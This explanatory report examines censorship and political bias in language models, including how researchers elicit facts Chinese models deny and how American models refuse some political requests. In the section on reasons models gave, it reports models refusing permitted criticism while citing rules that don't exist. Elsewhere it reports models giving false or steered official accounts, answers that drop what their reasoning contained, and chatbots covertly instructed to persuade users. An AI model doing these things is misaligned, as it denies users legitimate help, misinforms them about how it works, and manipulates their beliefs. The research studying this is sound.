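When a Chinese model gives a false account of the Tiananmen killings, it may never have learned what happened, because censors or filters kept true accounts out of its training texts. Or it may have learned the facts in pretraining and then been trained not to state them in post-training. Both explanations can apply to the same model, for different events.

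Repairing a censored model usually takes less training if it has already learned the facts than if it must be taught them. An auditor can also draw different conclusions in the two cases. A fact may be missing from the training texts by accident, but a model that has learned a fact and keeps denying it was probably trained to do so, although a large amount of state media in the training texts could have a similar effect.

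It is much easier to prove that a model has stored a fact than that it hasn't. One correct, detailed answer is enough, as long as the question didn't give the facts away. Even a hundred wrong answers prove little, because the model might still answer correctly if the question were reworded or asked in another language.

### Correct answers from censored models

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, ten times each. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an American model's answers and checked with another model. The Qwen models often made false claims about the Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, but sometimes answered the same question correctly. When the researchers asked a model to judge its own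 answers, it identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

Several interventions made true answers more common. One of the most reliable was fine-tuning on general examples of honesty unrelated to the sensitive subjects. Those examples can't have taught the models anything about the Uyghurs, so the models must have learned the additional facts in earlier training. No method removed all the false answers, and letting the models reason before answering made little difference.

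The researchers favored questions that drew a mix of true and false answers over questions that the models always refused. So the study shows that these models know some of what they deny, but not how much. It also used well-known topics that foreign texts cover at length. The model in Pan and Xu's study that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist may really know nothing about him.

Changing the language of a question can also reveal what a model knows. In the study that paired Tiananmen with Kent State, Frank asked GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, 32 sensitive questions in English and got detailed, accurate answers to all of them. When asked in Chinese, the model refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

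A model's answers can depend on which company runs it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. One version's answers differed clearly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but those from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. If both versions used the same weights, those weights contain more information than the first version's answers suggest. But Amazon could have changed the model or its instructions.

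### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

R1 displays its reasoning before its answer, so researchers can look for material that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. The audit in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* made this comparison in February and March 2025. It asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have censored. It also used 20 subjects unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

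R1 gave no answer on 12 of the 646 subjects (1.9%). Four of these produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced a blank. On another 72 subjects (11.1%), the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the final answer contained none. These omissions were most common with questions about legal institutions, politics and history, and never occurred with the 20 unrelated subjects. Counting only errors and blanks would have missed most of the affected answers.

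To estimate what R1 would have answered if it had followed its own reasoning, the researchers also gave that reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, and treated its reply as the expected answer. They then compared its wording with R1's. R1's answers less often contained words such as "transparency", "data" and "objective". On general subjects, as opposed to specific events, they more often contained words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

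This is good evidence that R1's answers sometimes drop the subject of its reasoning, but weaker evidence that R1 had learned the missing facts. Reasoning usually begins by restating the question, so a keyword can appear there even if the model has learned nothing about the event. An answer can also discuss an event without using the question's words. V3 is an imperfect standard too, because it is another Chinese model with its own training. It received the reasoning as a bare prompt and may sometimes have reviewed the text instead of continuing it, which would explain why "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the words missing from R1's answers.

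The comparison can't detect anything if the reasoning is censored too. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Meta's Llama. In nearly all of its refusals, the model ended its reasoning as soon as it began. It did the same before some short, harmless answers, so empty reasoning isn't a reliable sign of censorship. When the researchers intervened at the reasoning stage, the model could give a detailed account of the Tiananmen protests. When they simply asked it to list its forbidden topics, it named none of the Chinese political ones.

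### What a probe can show

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for traces of censorship in its internal activity. While a model processes a question, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) produces a long list of numbers. In a model with 4,096 numbers per layer, a linear probe calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

The h values are the model's numbers, and the researcher's software sets the w values and b. The probe puts a question in one group if the score is positive and in the other if it is negative.

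Frank trained probes on 48 questions, half of them politically sensitive in China and half matched questions about other subjects. In all nine open-weight models, the probes sorted every question correctly at every layer tested. This accuracy doesn't show that the models have a special representation of Chinese political taboos, because probes also separated questions about food from questions about technology perfectly, and they still scored 100% in nearly every layer after Frank shuffled the labels at random.

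A straight line on a sheet of paper can split any three points into any two groups, as long as the points aren't in a row. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so a probe that uses 4,096 numbers can generally split up to 4,097 questions into any two groups, and a perfect score on only 48 questions is guaranteed.

A more demanding test trains the probe on five subjects and tests it on the sixth. Average accuracy on the sixth subject was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models tested. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about half the time on questions left out of training. So the models seem to represent political sensitivity in general, although some subjects had as few as two test questions, and Frank reported each model's best layer, chosen after seeing the results.

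A model can recognise a sensitive subject without censoring it. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99% on this test. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model whose activity also separated the two kinds of question, refused none of the political prompts in English and 6.2% in Chinese. Recognising the subject doesn't show that a model knows the facts either, because it could associate the word "Tiananmen" with danger without having learned who shot whom.

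### Detect, route, write

Frank explains these results with a three-step account. The model first detects that a question is politically sensitive. It then "routes" the question to a policy learned in post-training, such as answering plainly, refusing or giving the official version. Finally, it writes an answer that follows the policy. All the models detect sensitive questions, but routing differs between developers. Frank calls this a descriptive framework and didn't observe separate parts of a model carrying out the steps.

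Frank identified the pattern of activity that distinguished politically sensitive questions from others and suppressed it while four models answered. The refusals disappeared, but suppressing unrelated patterns, such as the one for formal language, had little effect. The political pattern therefore seems to help cause the refusals.

The intervention improved the answers of three of the four models only slightly, although Frank says these models then gave accurate answers. Human raters judged 15 of their 32 answers accurate before the intervention and 17 after it. Partly accurate answers rose from five to seven, and evasive ones fell from six to four. One of the three models was Microsoft's Phi, which is not a good example of Chinese censorship. The models clearly had some of the facts, but they had stated many of them before the intervention.

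The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, and the Battle of Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao briefly invited criticism of the party. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that in this model the political signal is mixed up with knowledge of the events, so suppressing the signal damages the knowledge. Some of the damage may also come from the strength of the intervention, since another 19% of the answers were incoherent. The errors therefore don't show that Qwen3-8B never learned about Tiananmen. Casademunt and colleagues got correct answers on such subjects from two other Qwen3 models.

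### From refusal to steering

Tests of four Qwen models from three generations suggest that Alibaba's models are moving from refusing questions to answering them with the official view. Frank asked each model 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese, and an AI judge rated from 1 to 5 how closely the answers followed the party line.

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average steering score of the other answers |
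|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6.2%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

All of these models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events. The two newest models would appear completely open on a test that counted only refusals.

The fall from 25% to zero is a difference of four answers, and refusals had risen before they fell. The AI judge also considered two of the 9B model's answers, both short scripts, close to refusals. Frank showed how misleading small samples can be by testing a larger group of models first with 8 prompts per condition and then with 32. With 8, Moonshot's Kimi K2 refused or evaded questions about China 88 percentage points more often than the matched questions. With 32, the gap was 9 points.

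The steering scores depend on a single judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a related task, a human rater agreed with only 14 of the 43 answers it labelled politically evasive. The evidence that steering happens is stronger than the evidence for the trend. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese answers from each of four models and found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5's answers and 78% of those from a small DeepSeek model. They found none in GLM-4's answers, which also came from a Chinese model, and judged 88% of them accurate. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that also process images, again all fairly small.

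Steering also makes it harder to find out what a model knows, because a fluent official account looks the same whether or not the model has learned another version.

### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

If post-training hides facts, more post-training should be able to restore them. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove censorship. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had triggered censored answers. It then trained the model on factual answers to such questions.

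Perplexity tested *R1 1776*, its retrained version of R1, on more than 1,000 examples with human and AI judges, and says the model now answers fully and without bias. According to the model's page, its scores on mathematics and reasoning matched the original's. But Perplexity didn't disclose where the answers used in training came from. If those answers contained facts that R1 hadn't learned, the training taught the model those facts instead of uncovering them, and a test on the same subjects can't distinguish between the two. Training on half of the 300 subjects and testing on the other half would help.

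Microsoft reports in *MAI-DS-R1* that it retrained R1 on about 350,000 examples covering subjects with reported biases, plus 110,000 safety examples, and used R1 itself to generate the reasoning and answers. It also reports that the retrained model answered most of the questions R1 had blocked. This suggests that R1 already had much of the information, unless Microsoft's prompts supplied it.

Retraining can also mask a model's censorship without removing it. Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. Rager and colleagues compared two copies of a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The quantized copy refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision copy answered, most of them politically sensitive in China. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the quantized copy apologised and said it couldn't answer. Perplexity had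 checked the full-precision model during development but served users a quantized one. It had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

Rounding a model's weights can't teach it which subjects the Chinese government dislikes, so the tendency to refuse must have survived Perplexity's training, much as knowledge of Tiananmen seems to have survived DeepSeek's.

### Distilled models

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested in July 2026 whether distilling a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also passes on its censorship. Albergotti (2026) reported the results for Semafor in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that they existed. The model trained on its outputs answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

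The details make this less surprising than the headline. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, summarised the study in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, which he posted online as cgorlla. The student, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, was trained only on finance problems with no content sensitive in China. CTGT then tested it on 152 pairs of questions, one of which paired the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched a sample of 96 human scores. On the main political set, DeepSeek's scores on the China-related questions and their counterparts differed by 45 points. Each student's gap stayed within one point of its original model's.

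GPT-OSS never had DeepSeek's censorship, so there was none to undo. Its answer about the Uyghurs came from OpenAI's training and isn't evidence of what DeepSeek's model knows. The study does address a real concern, since earlier experiments on "subliminal learning" found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from unrelated data, even a liking for owls from lists of numbers. But in those experiments the teacher and student shared a base model, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS do not.

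Censorship can pass to an American model through distillation. The R1-based Llama that Rager and colleagues studied refused questions about Taiwan, protests and human rights in China, which the ordinary Llama answered. Casademunt and colleagues left the same model out of their tests because it gave far fewer false answers than the original R1. The distilled Llama seems to have learned R1's refusals more readily than its false claims, perhaps because Llama had already learned the facts. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next, and Gorlla thinks censorship is more likely to carry over in that combination.

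## What do American models leave out, and does training for neutrality work?

American developers have no legal duty to promote official values, but their models also refuse some political requests much more often than others. In the place-name experiment, the American models refused about 23% of requests set in China and almost none set elsewhere. An Oversight Board study published in July 2026 found a similar gap for other governments that punish their critics.

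### Flyers and limericks about leaders

In March 2026 the Board tested eight models from five American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and two from China's DeepSeek. It compared five "restrictive" countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five "permissive" places that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

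Two of the seven prompts asked for criticism, one as a flyer for a protest in the country and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, and two asked the model to justify or satirise violence. The researchers sent each prompt five times for each of four targets per country, such as a named leader or the ruling party, and got 13,524 usable answers. They turned off the cloud providers' content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models. A flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral also counted as a refusal.

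The models refused 14% of requests to criticise permissive governments and 34% of requests to criticise restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries. Because the sample covered only ten places, the margin of error is wide, from 2.8 to 27. The gap remains when DeepSeek's two models are left out, with averages of 16% and 34% by a rough calculation.

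The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the eight for which the Board's text gives both figures.

| Model | Refusals to criticise permissive governments | Refusals to criticise restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
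| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

When the researchers asked for opinions, the gap disappeared, and the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. They also refused nearly all requests about violence (94% for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones).

When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to say users should support permissive governments, yet less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Meta's Llama never advised supporting a restrictive government and nearly always cited human rights, but it often said there were no good reasons to join a protest against one. These results mostly reflect the few models that answered readily. Both DeepSeek models, for example, always advised against protesting Chinese targets.

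The study measures whether a model will write criticism, not whether it leaves out facts. A model that won't make a flyer about the Saudi crown prince may still fully answer a question about his record. The Board also used only two prompts for critical material, both in English. It tested the models through programming interfaces, so the apps may behave differently.

### The reasons models gave

Many refusals cited rules that don't seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, once stating that it couldn't criticise him "or any other political leader". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused four of the five flyers about the Saudi crown prince, stating that it couldn't criticise heads of state, but it also wrote every flyer about Trump and Charles.

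A user who asked only about Xi would have no reason to doubt the explanation. The refusal withholds the flyer and also misinforms the user about how the product works.

### Danger, law or training data?

The models may have refused because protesting in a restrictive country is dangerous. Two results fit this explanation. Of the models that refused any requests, nearly all refused to write flyers, which people use to organise, more often than limericks. And when models advised against joining a protest, 57% of their explanations for restrictive countries mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive ones. The Board worries that people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate against China or Saudi Arabia may get less help. But its flyer prompt placed the protest in the country itself and didn't mention that the requests came from Australia, so the prompt could reasonably be read as asking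 for flyers to hand out in Riyadh.

Taiwan is harder to explain this way. People there can criticise the president freely, yet requests about Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests to criticise Taiwanese targets and 47.5% of those about targets in the other four permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%.

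Another possibility is that the models have learned to apply foreign laws. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, in nearly all its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. But Turkey also prosecutes people for criticising the authorities, and Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer about President Erdoğan. A model applying local law would have refused those too. Perhaps articles about the Thai king mention the law so often that models associate the two, while articles about Erdoğan mostly discuss politics.

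Gaps in the training data are an unlikely cause, because the models had clearly learned the criticisms. Llama listed repression in Xinjiang and Tibet when asked whether to support the Chinese Communist Party. The training texts may instead have taught the models which subjects people treat as sensitive, which would explain the Taiwan results. But this can't be the full explanation, because Google's two models probably learned from similar texts, yet one refused no requests about restrictive countries and the other refused 30%. Post-training seems to determine whether a model avoids the subjects it has learned are sensitive.

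The Board found no evidence of a government request behind the refusals. Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, suggests in *An Export We Don't Want* that many of the effects could come from "inadequate due diligence rather than deliberate censorship". A developer might train a model to be careful about protests in general and never check which governments benefit. Repeating the flyer request for a protest outside the Chinese embassy in Canberra would help identify the cause. If refusals fell to the level for Chile, the likely cause would be concern for users' safety, but if they stayed high, it would be the protest's target.

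### How OpenAI tests for neutrality

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash declined opinion questions most often in the Board's study, while Grok, Llama and both DeepSeek models hardly ever did. The Board attributes these differences mainly to developers' choices. American companies have had political reasons to make such choices. Fortune (2025) describes the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", which includes neutrality rules for federal purchases.

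OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides bias into five behaviours:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when there are several legitimate ones
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The company wrote questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, one neutral version is about the border's role in security and the economy, while a charged one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". The company uses a GPT-5 model to grade each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

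The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. They did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal questions moved the answers more than charged conservative questions. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score a perfect zero. OpenAI's post doesn't describe the training that produced the improvement.

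OpenAI also applied the test to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most questions aren't political, so the rate among political answers is higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all answers would be about 0.17% of the political ones, or one in 575. That is still far below the *Washington Post*'s result for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, which gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The *Post*'s word limit explains part of the difference, and the rest probably depends on what each grader counted as bias.

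Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI's paper does not match the company's talk of objectivity. Most of the five behaviours it tests concern how the model treats the user or presents itself, and none is simply getting a fact wrong. A model could give a false account of a bill and still score well, provided it stayed calm, took no side and flattered no one. The test also leaves out web search, although the sources a chatbot retrieves can change its answer completely.

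### How Anthropic trains and tests Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that the company wants Claude to give balanced information, keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, stay accurate, and be able to argue for most viewpoints well enough that their supporters would recognise the case as their own.

Anthropic uses two methods to make Claude politically even-handed. In "character training", it writes down traits and rewards the model for answers that fit them. One trait is that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Anthropic also instructs Claude to be even-handed in the system prompt of its own app. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow these standards and can give it a political perspective.

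The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requests the same kind of answer for opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. A Claude model checks whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately records how often answers mention the opposing view and how often the tested model refuses to answer.

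In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The conditions weren't equal, because the Claude models had a system prompt asking for even-handedness, while Gemini and GPT-5 had no system prompt.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left because of the training data available on the internet, and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides of contentious issues. It reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% for Llama 3.3 to below 2% for Llama 4. In Anthropic's test, however, Llama 4 refused 9% of the time, more than any other model tested. The two companies used different questions, so both figures could be right, but both companies have a stake in the results.

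### Newer scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, without a system prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. If each pair of prompts either passes or fails, about 23 pairs were uneven, down from 69. Refusals in the same tests fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests for attempts to persuade the user.

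Instructions can't explain that improvement, so something in the training must have caused it. It's less clear whether the character training was responsible, because Anthropic hasn't published a comparison with an otherwise identical model without it. Harrison reports that many models can also take a more neutral stance when prompted to, and that more users trust the result.

The scores are now so high that the test can hardly measure further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from an automated news site, reports that Anthropic scored three of its 5.5 models at 99% in October. The site also tested two of those models on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated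 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm a figure like 99%, but the result also suggests a high degree of even-handedness. So does the LessWrong rerun of the *Post*'s test, in which Claude Opus 4.8's left-only answers fell to zero.

### What a paired score can miss

A high score here doesn't show which side the remaining failures favour, and neither does the average helpfulness score in Phan and colleagues' test. Averaging also gives every topic the same weight, so a lean on abortion counts no more than a lean on an issue that few voters care about.

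The results also depend on the grader. Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the judge, and the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. For example, a model might write an essay in favour of stricter gun laws for one user, but give another user who asks for an essay against them only a polite, neutral paragraph about how people disagree.

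Most of the prompts ask the model to argue, write or joke for one side, which isn't how most people use it for politics. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations in its app on Election Day touched on politics, and that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. An omission could do more harm there than in a presidential race, because voters have probably heard less about a local judge from other sources. A model can write equally good essays for opposing sides and still leave out an important fact when someone asks an open question about that judge.

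Neutrality between American parties also doesn't guarantee equal treatment of governments. The Board tested Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 95% and 94% on Anthropic's test. Sonnet was more than three times as likely to refuse to criticize restrictive governments as permissive ones, and both models treated Taiwan's leaders differently from those of other democracies. The Board didn't use Anthropic's system prompt, which may have affected the results. But Anthropic's test probably wouldn't have detected these differences anyway, because it mainly covers American politics.

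### Does training for truth make a model lean left?

Developers want models to be both accurate and neutral, but there is some evidence that the two aims conflict. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues studied reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). Reward models score answers during preference training, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score highly, so a political lean in the reward model can pass to the chatbot.

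They began with three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, and found that all three leaned left. Then they trained their own reward models to give high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones. They started from Pythia base models of three sizes and used four collections of facts, which covered science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. Very little of this material was political, and they removed what they found. Finally, they had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

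Left-leaning statements got a higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the larger models usually leaned further left. The researchers considered whether false statements and right-wing statements share a feature of style, such as more negative words. A very simple model that learned only short word sequences reproduced the lean on only one of the four datasets, so style probably isn't the main cause.

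The results by topic don't fit well with the interpretation that the facts themselves favour the left. If accuracy were the reason, the lean should be strongest where there is a large body of scientific evidence, as with climate change. In the truth-trained models, climate change didn't stand out, and the strongest left lean was on labour unions. On taxation and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements. Most of the paired statements were also opinions that no collection of facts could settle. For example, a model can't learn whether unions are good for workers from facts about chemistry.

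Later work on training data suggests another explanation. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in public collections of training text. The reward models may have learned to prefer text that resembles the reliable-sounding text they had already seen, and more of that text may have been left-leaning. Kamal and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on almost anything can shift a model's political scores. To rule out an effect of fine-tuning itself, Fulay and colleagues would have needed a control, such as a reward model trained to prefer shorter answers. If that model also leaned left, a preference for truth would not explain the lean.

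The study also covers only small, old models, and only reward models rather than finished chatbots. Newer results suggest that developers can improve neutrality without an obvious loss of accuracy. Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than Mythos 5, and its net accuracy on factual questions was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. But the factual questions were general, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model still states politically unwelcome facts plainly.

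### When balance misstates a fact

Giving both sides equal treatment misleads people when one side is wrong. A chatbot that gave equal weight to the claims that humans are and are not warming the climate would pass a test of balance but misinform its users. To avoid this, Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist".

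These exceptions are sensible, but they leave the hardest decisions to the developer, who has to judge which views are legitimate and whether there is a consensus. The people who decide may share a political outlook and mistake a view that all their colleagues hold for an established fact. GPT-5.5's endorsement of abolishing the electoral college in the *Post*'s test looks like an example. A model could also learn this mistake from training texts in which most writers agree, without anyone at the company intending it.

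Complaints now come from both directions. In *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska's Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO*, published on the conservative site NewsBusters, Ruiz (2026) objects that Claude wouldn't say whether it was dirtier for a Democrat to endorse a Republican or for Democrats to recruit, as they reportedly did, a candidate with the same name as a sitting Republican senator. This is a question of value, so declining to answer follows Anthropic's policy. But a namesake on the ballot, unlike an endorsement, can trick people into voting for the wrong person, and most Democrats and Republicans would probably agree that deceiving voters is worse. Withholding a judgment both sides share doesn't protect anyone from political influence. The model should still say how good the evidence is that the recruitment happened.

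The opposite complaint comes from a group that questions data from the 2024 election, which Trump won. The Election Truth Alliance (2026), in *Change One Label, Flip the Verdict*, gave 45 models charts of the presidential vote in Georgia, with and without labels identifying the election. With the labels, most models changed their conclusions and became more reluctant to draw any from the patterns in the charts. The group regards this as bias.

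But a label is also evidence. An odd pattern in an anonymous chart could mean fraud, or it could mean that cities and rural areas vote differently, and knowing that the chart shows Georgia helps to distinguish the two. A model that ignored this would be reasoning badly. The group would have a better case if the models cited only the official result, since a stolen election would have an official result too. A model that treats a question as settled should be able to cite specific evidence, such as a recount or a county's voting history.

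## Do slanted answers change what people believe?

In experiments, a slanted chatbot can change people's views within minutes if they discuss the subject with it. But most people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot outside a study, and the only long trial of hidden persuasion in everyday use found a very small effect.

### Assistants with a hidden slant

Some researchers give people a slanted assistant without telling them. An early example is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds of them had a GPT-3 writing assistant with hidden instructions to suggest text for one side. These people were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose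 assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Few of them noticed the slant. Only 10% found the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% when it disagreed.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. In the first task, participants used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. They mostly treated it like a search engine, and about 81% of the opening questions took the form "What is…?". Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to the conservative proposals than Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal version became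 less favourable to those proposals.

On proposals that liberals usually support, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral version had already moved people of both parties to the left, so an answer can influence people even if nobody meant it to.

In the second task, people played a mayor dividing up a city's spare money. Democrats who discussed their plans with the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. The biased versions used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but framed the choice differently, which is an example of narrative steering. The conservative version, for instance, emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices.

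About 54% of the people who used a biased version recognised that it was biased, but they seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less influenced in a few of the comparisons. Neither result is strong, because the study was small and people who know about AI differ from others in many ways.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Both of those studies made people discuss the subject. In ordinary use, a chatbot secretly set up to promote a view can do so only if the subject comes up, unless it risks raising it unprompted, as Grok did with South Africa. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They built a chatbot app that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states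 to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly changed the chatbot's instructions for some users. For the next eight weeks, it argued against each of these users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic fit naturally into a conversation.

This moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely views vary between people), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point, but an effect of zero is within the margin of error.

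Another group used the unmodified chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the $1,500 payment.

The hidden arguments had less effect partly because they were rare. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden-persuasion group had encountered one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app. Even so, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the chatbot's arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The arguments were also short. The sentences that named the policy came to about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion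 was open.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the effect was about 0.1. This suggests some of the influence had faded, although Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't causal.

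Another experiment in the same project more closely resembles a user asking about a subject and getting a slanted answer. Before the main trial, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the app. The chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media positively to some participants and to give the others a balanced account. The positive version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore affect people's views for weeks once the subject comes up.

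### Chatbots that set out to persuade

Most experiments test open conversations with a chatbot. In December 2025, *Nature* published one by Hause Lin and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. One of Lin's co-authors told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. The outlet reports that the effects were roughly four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

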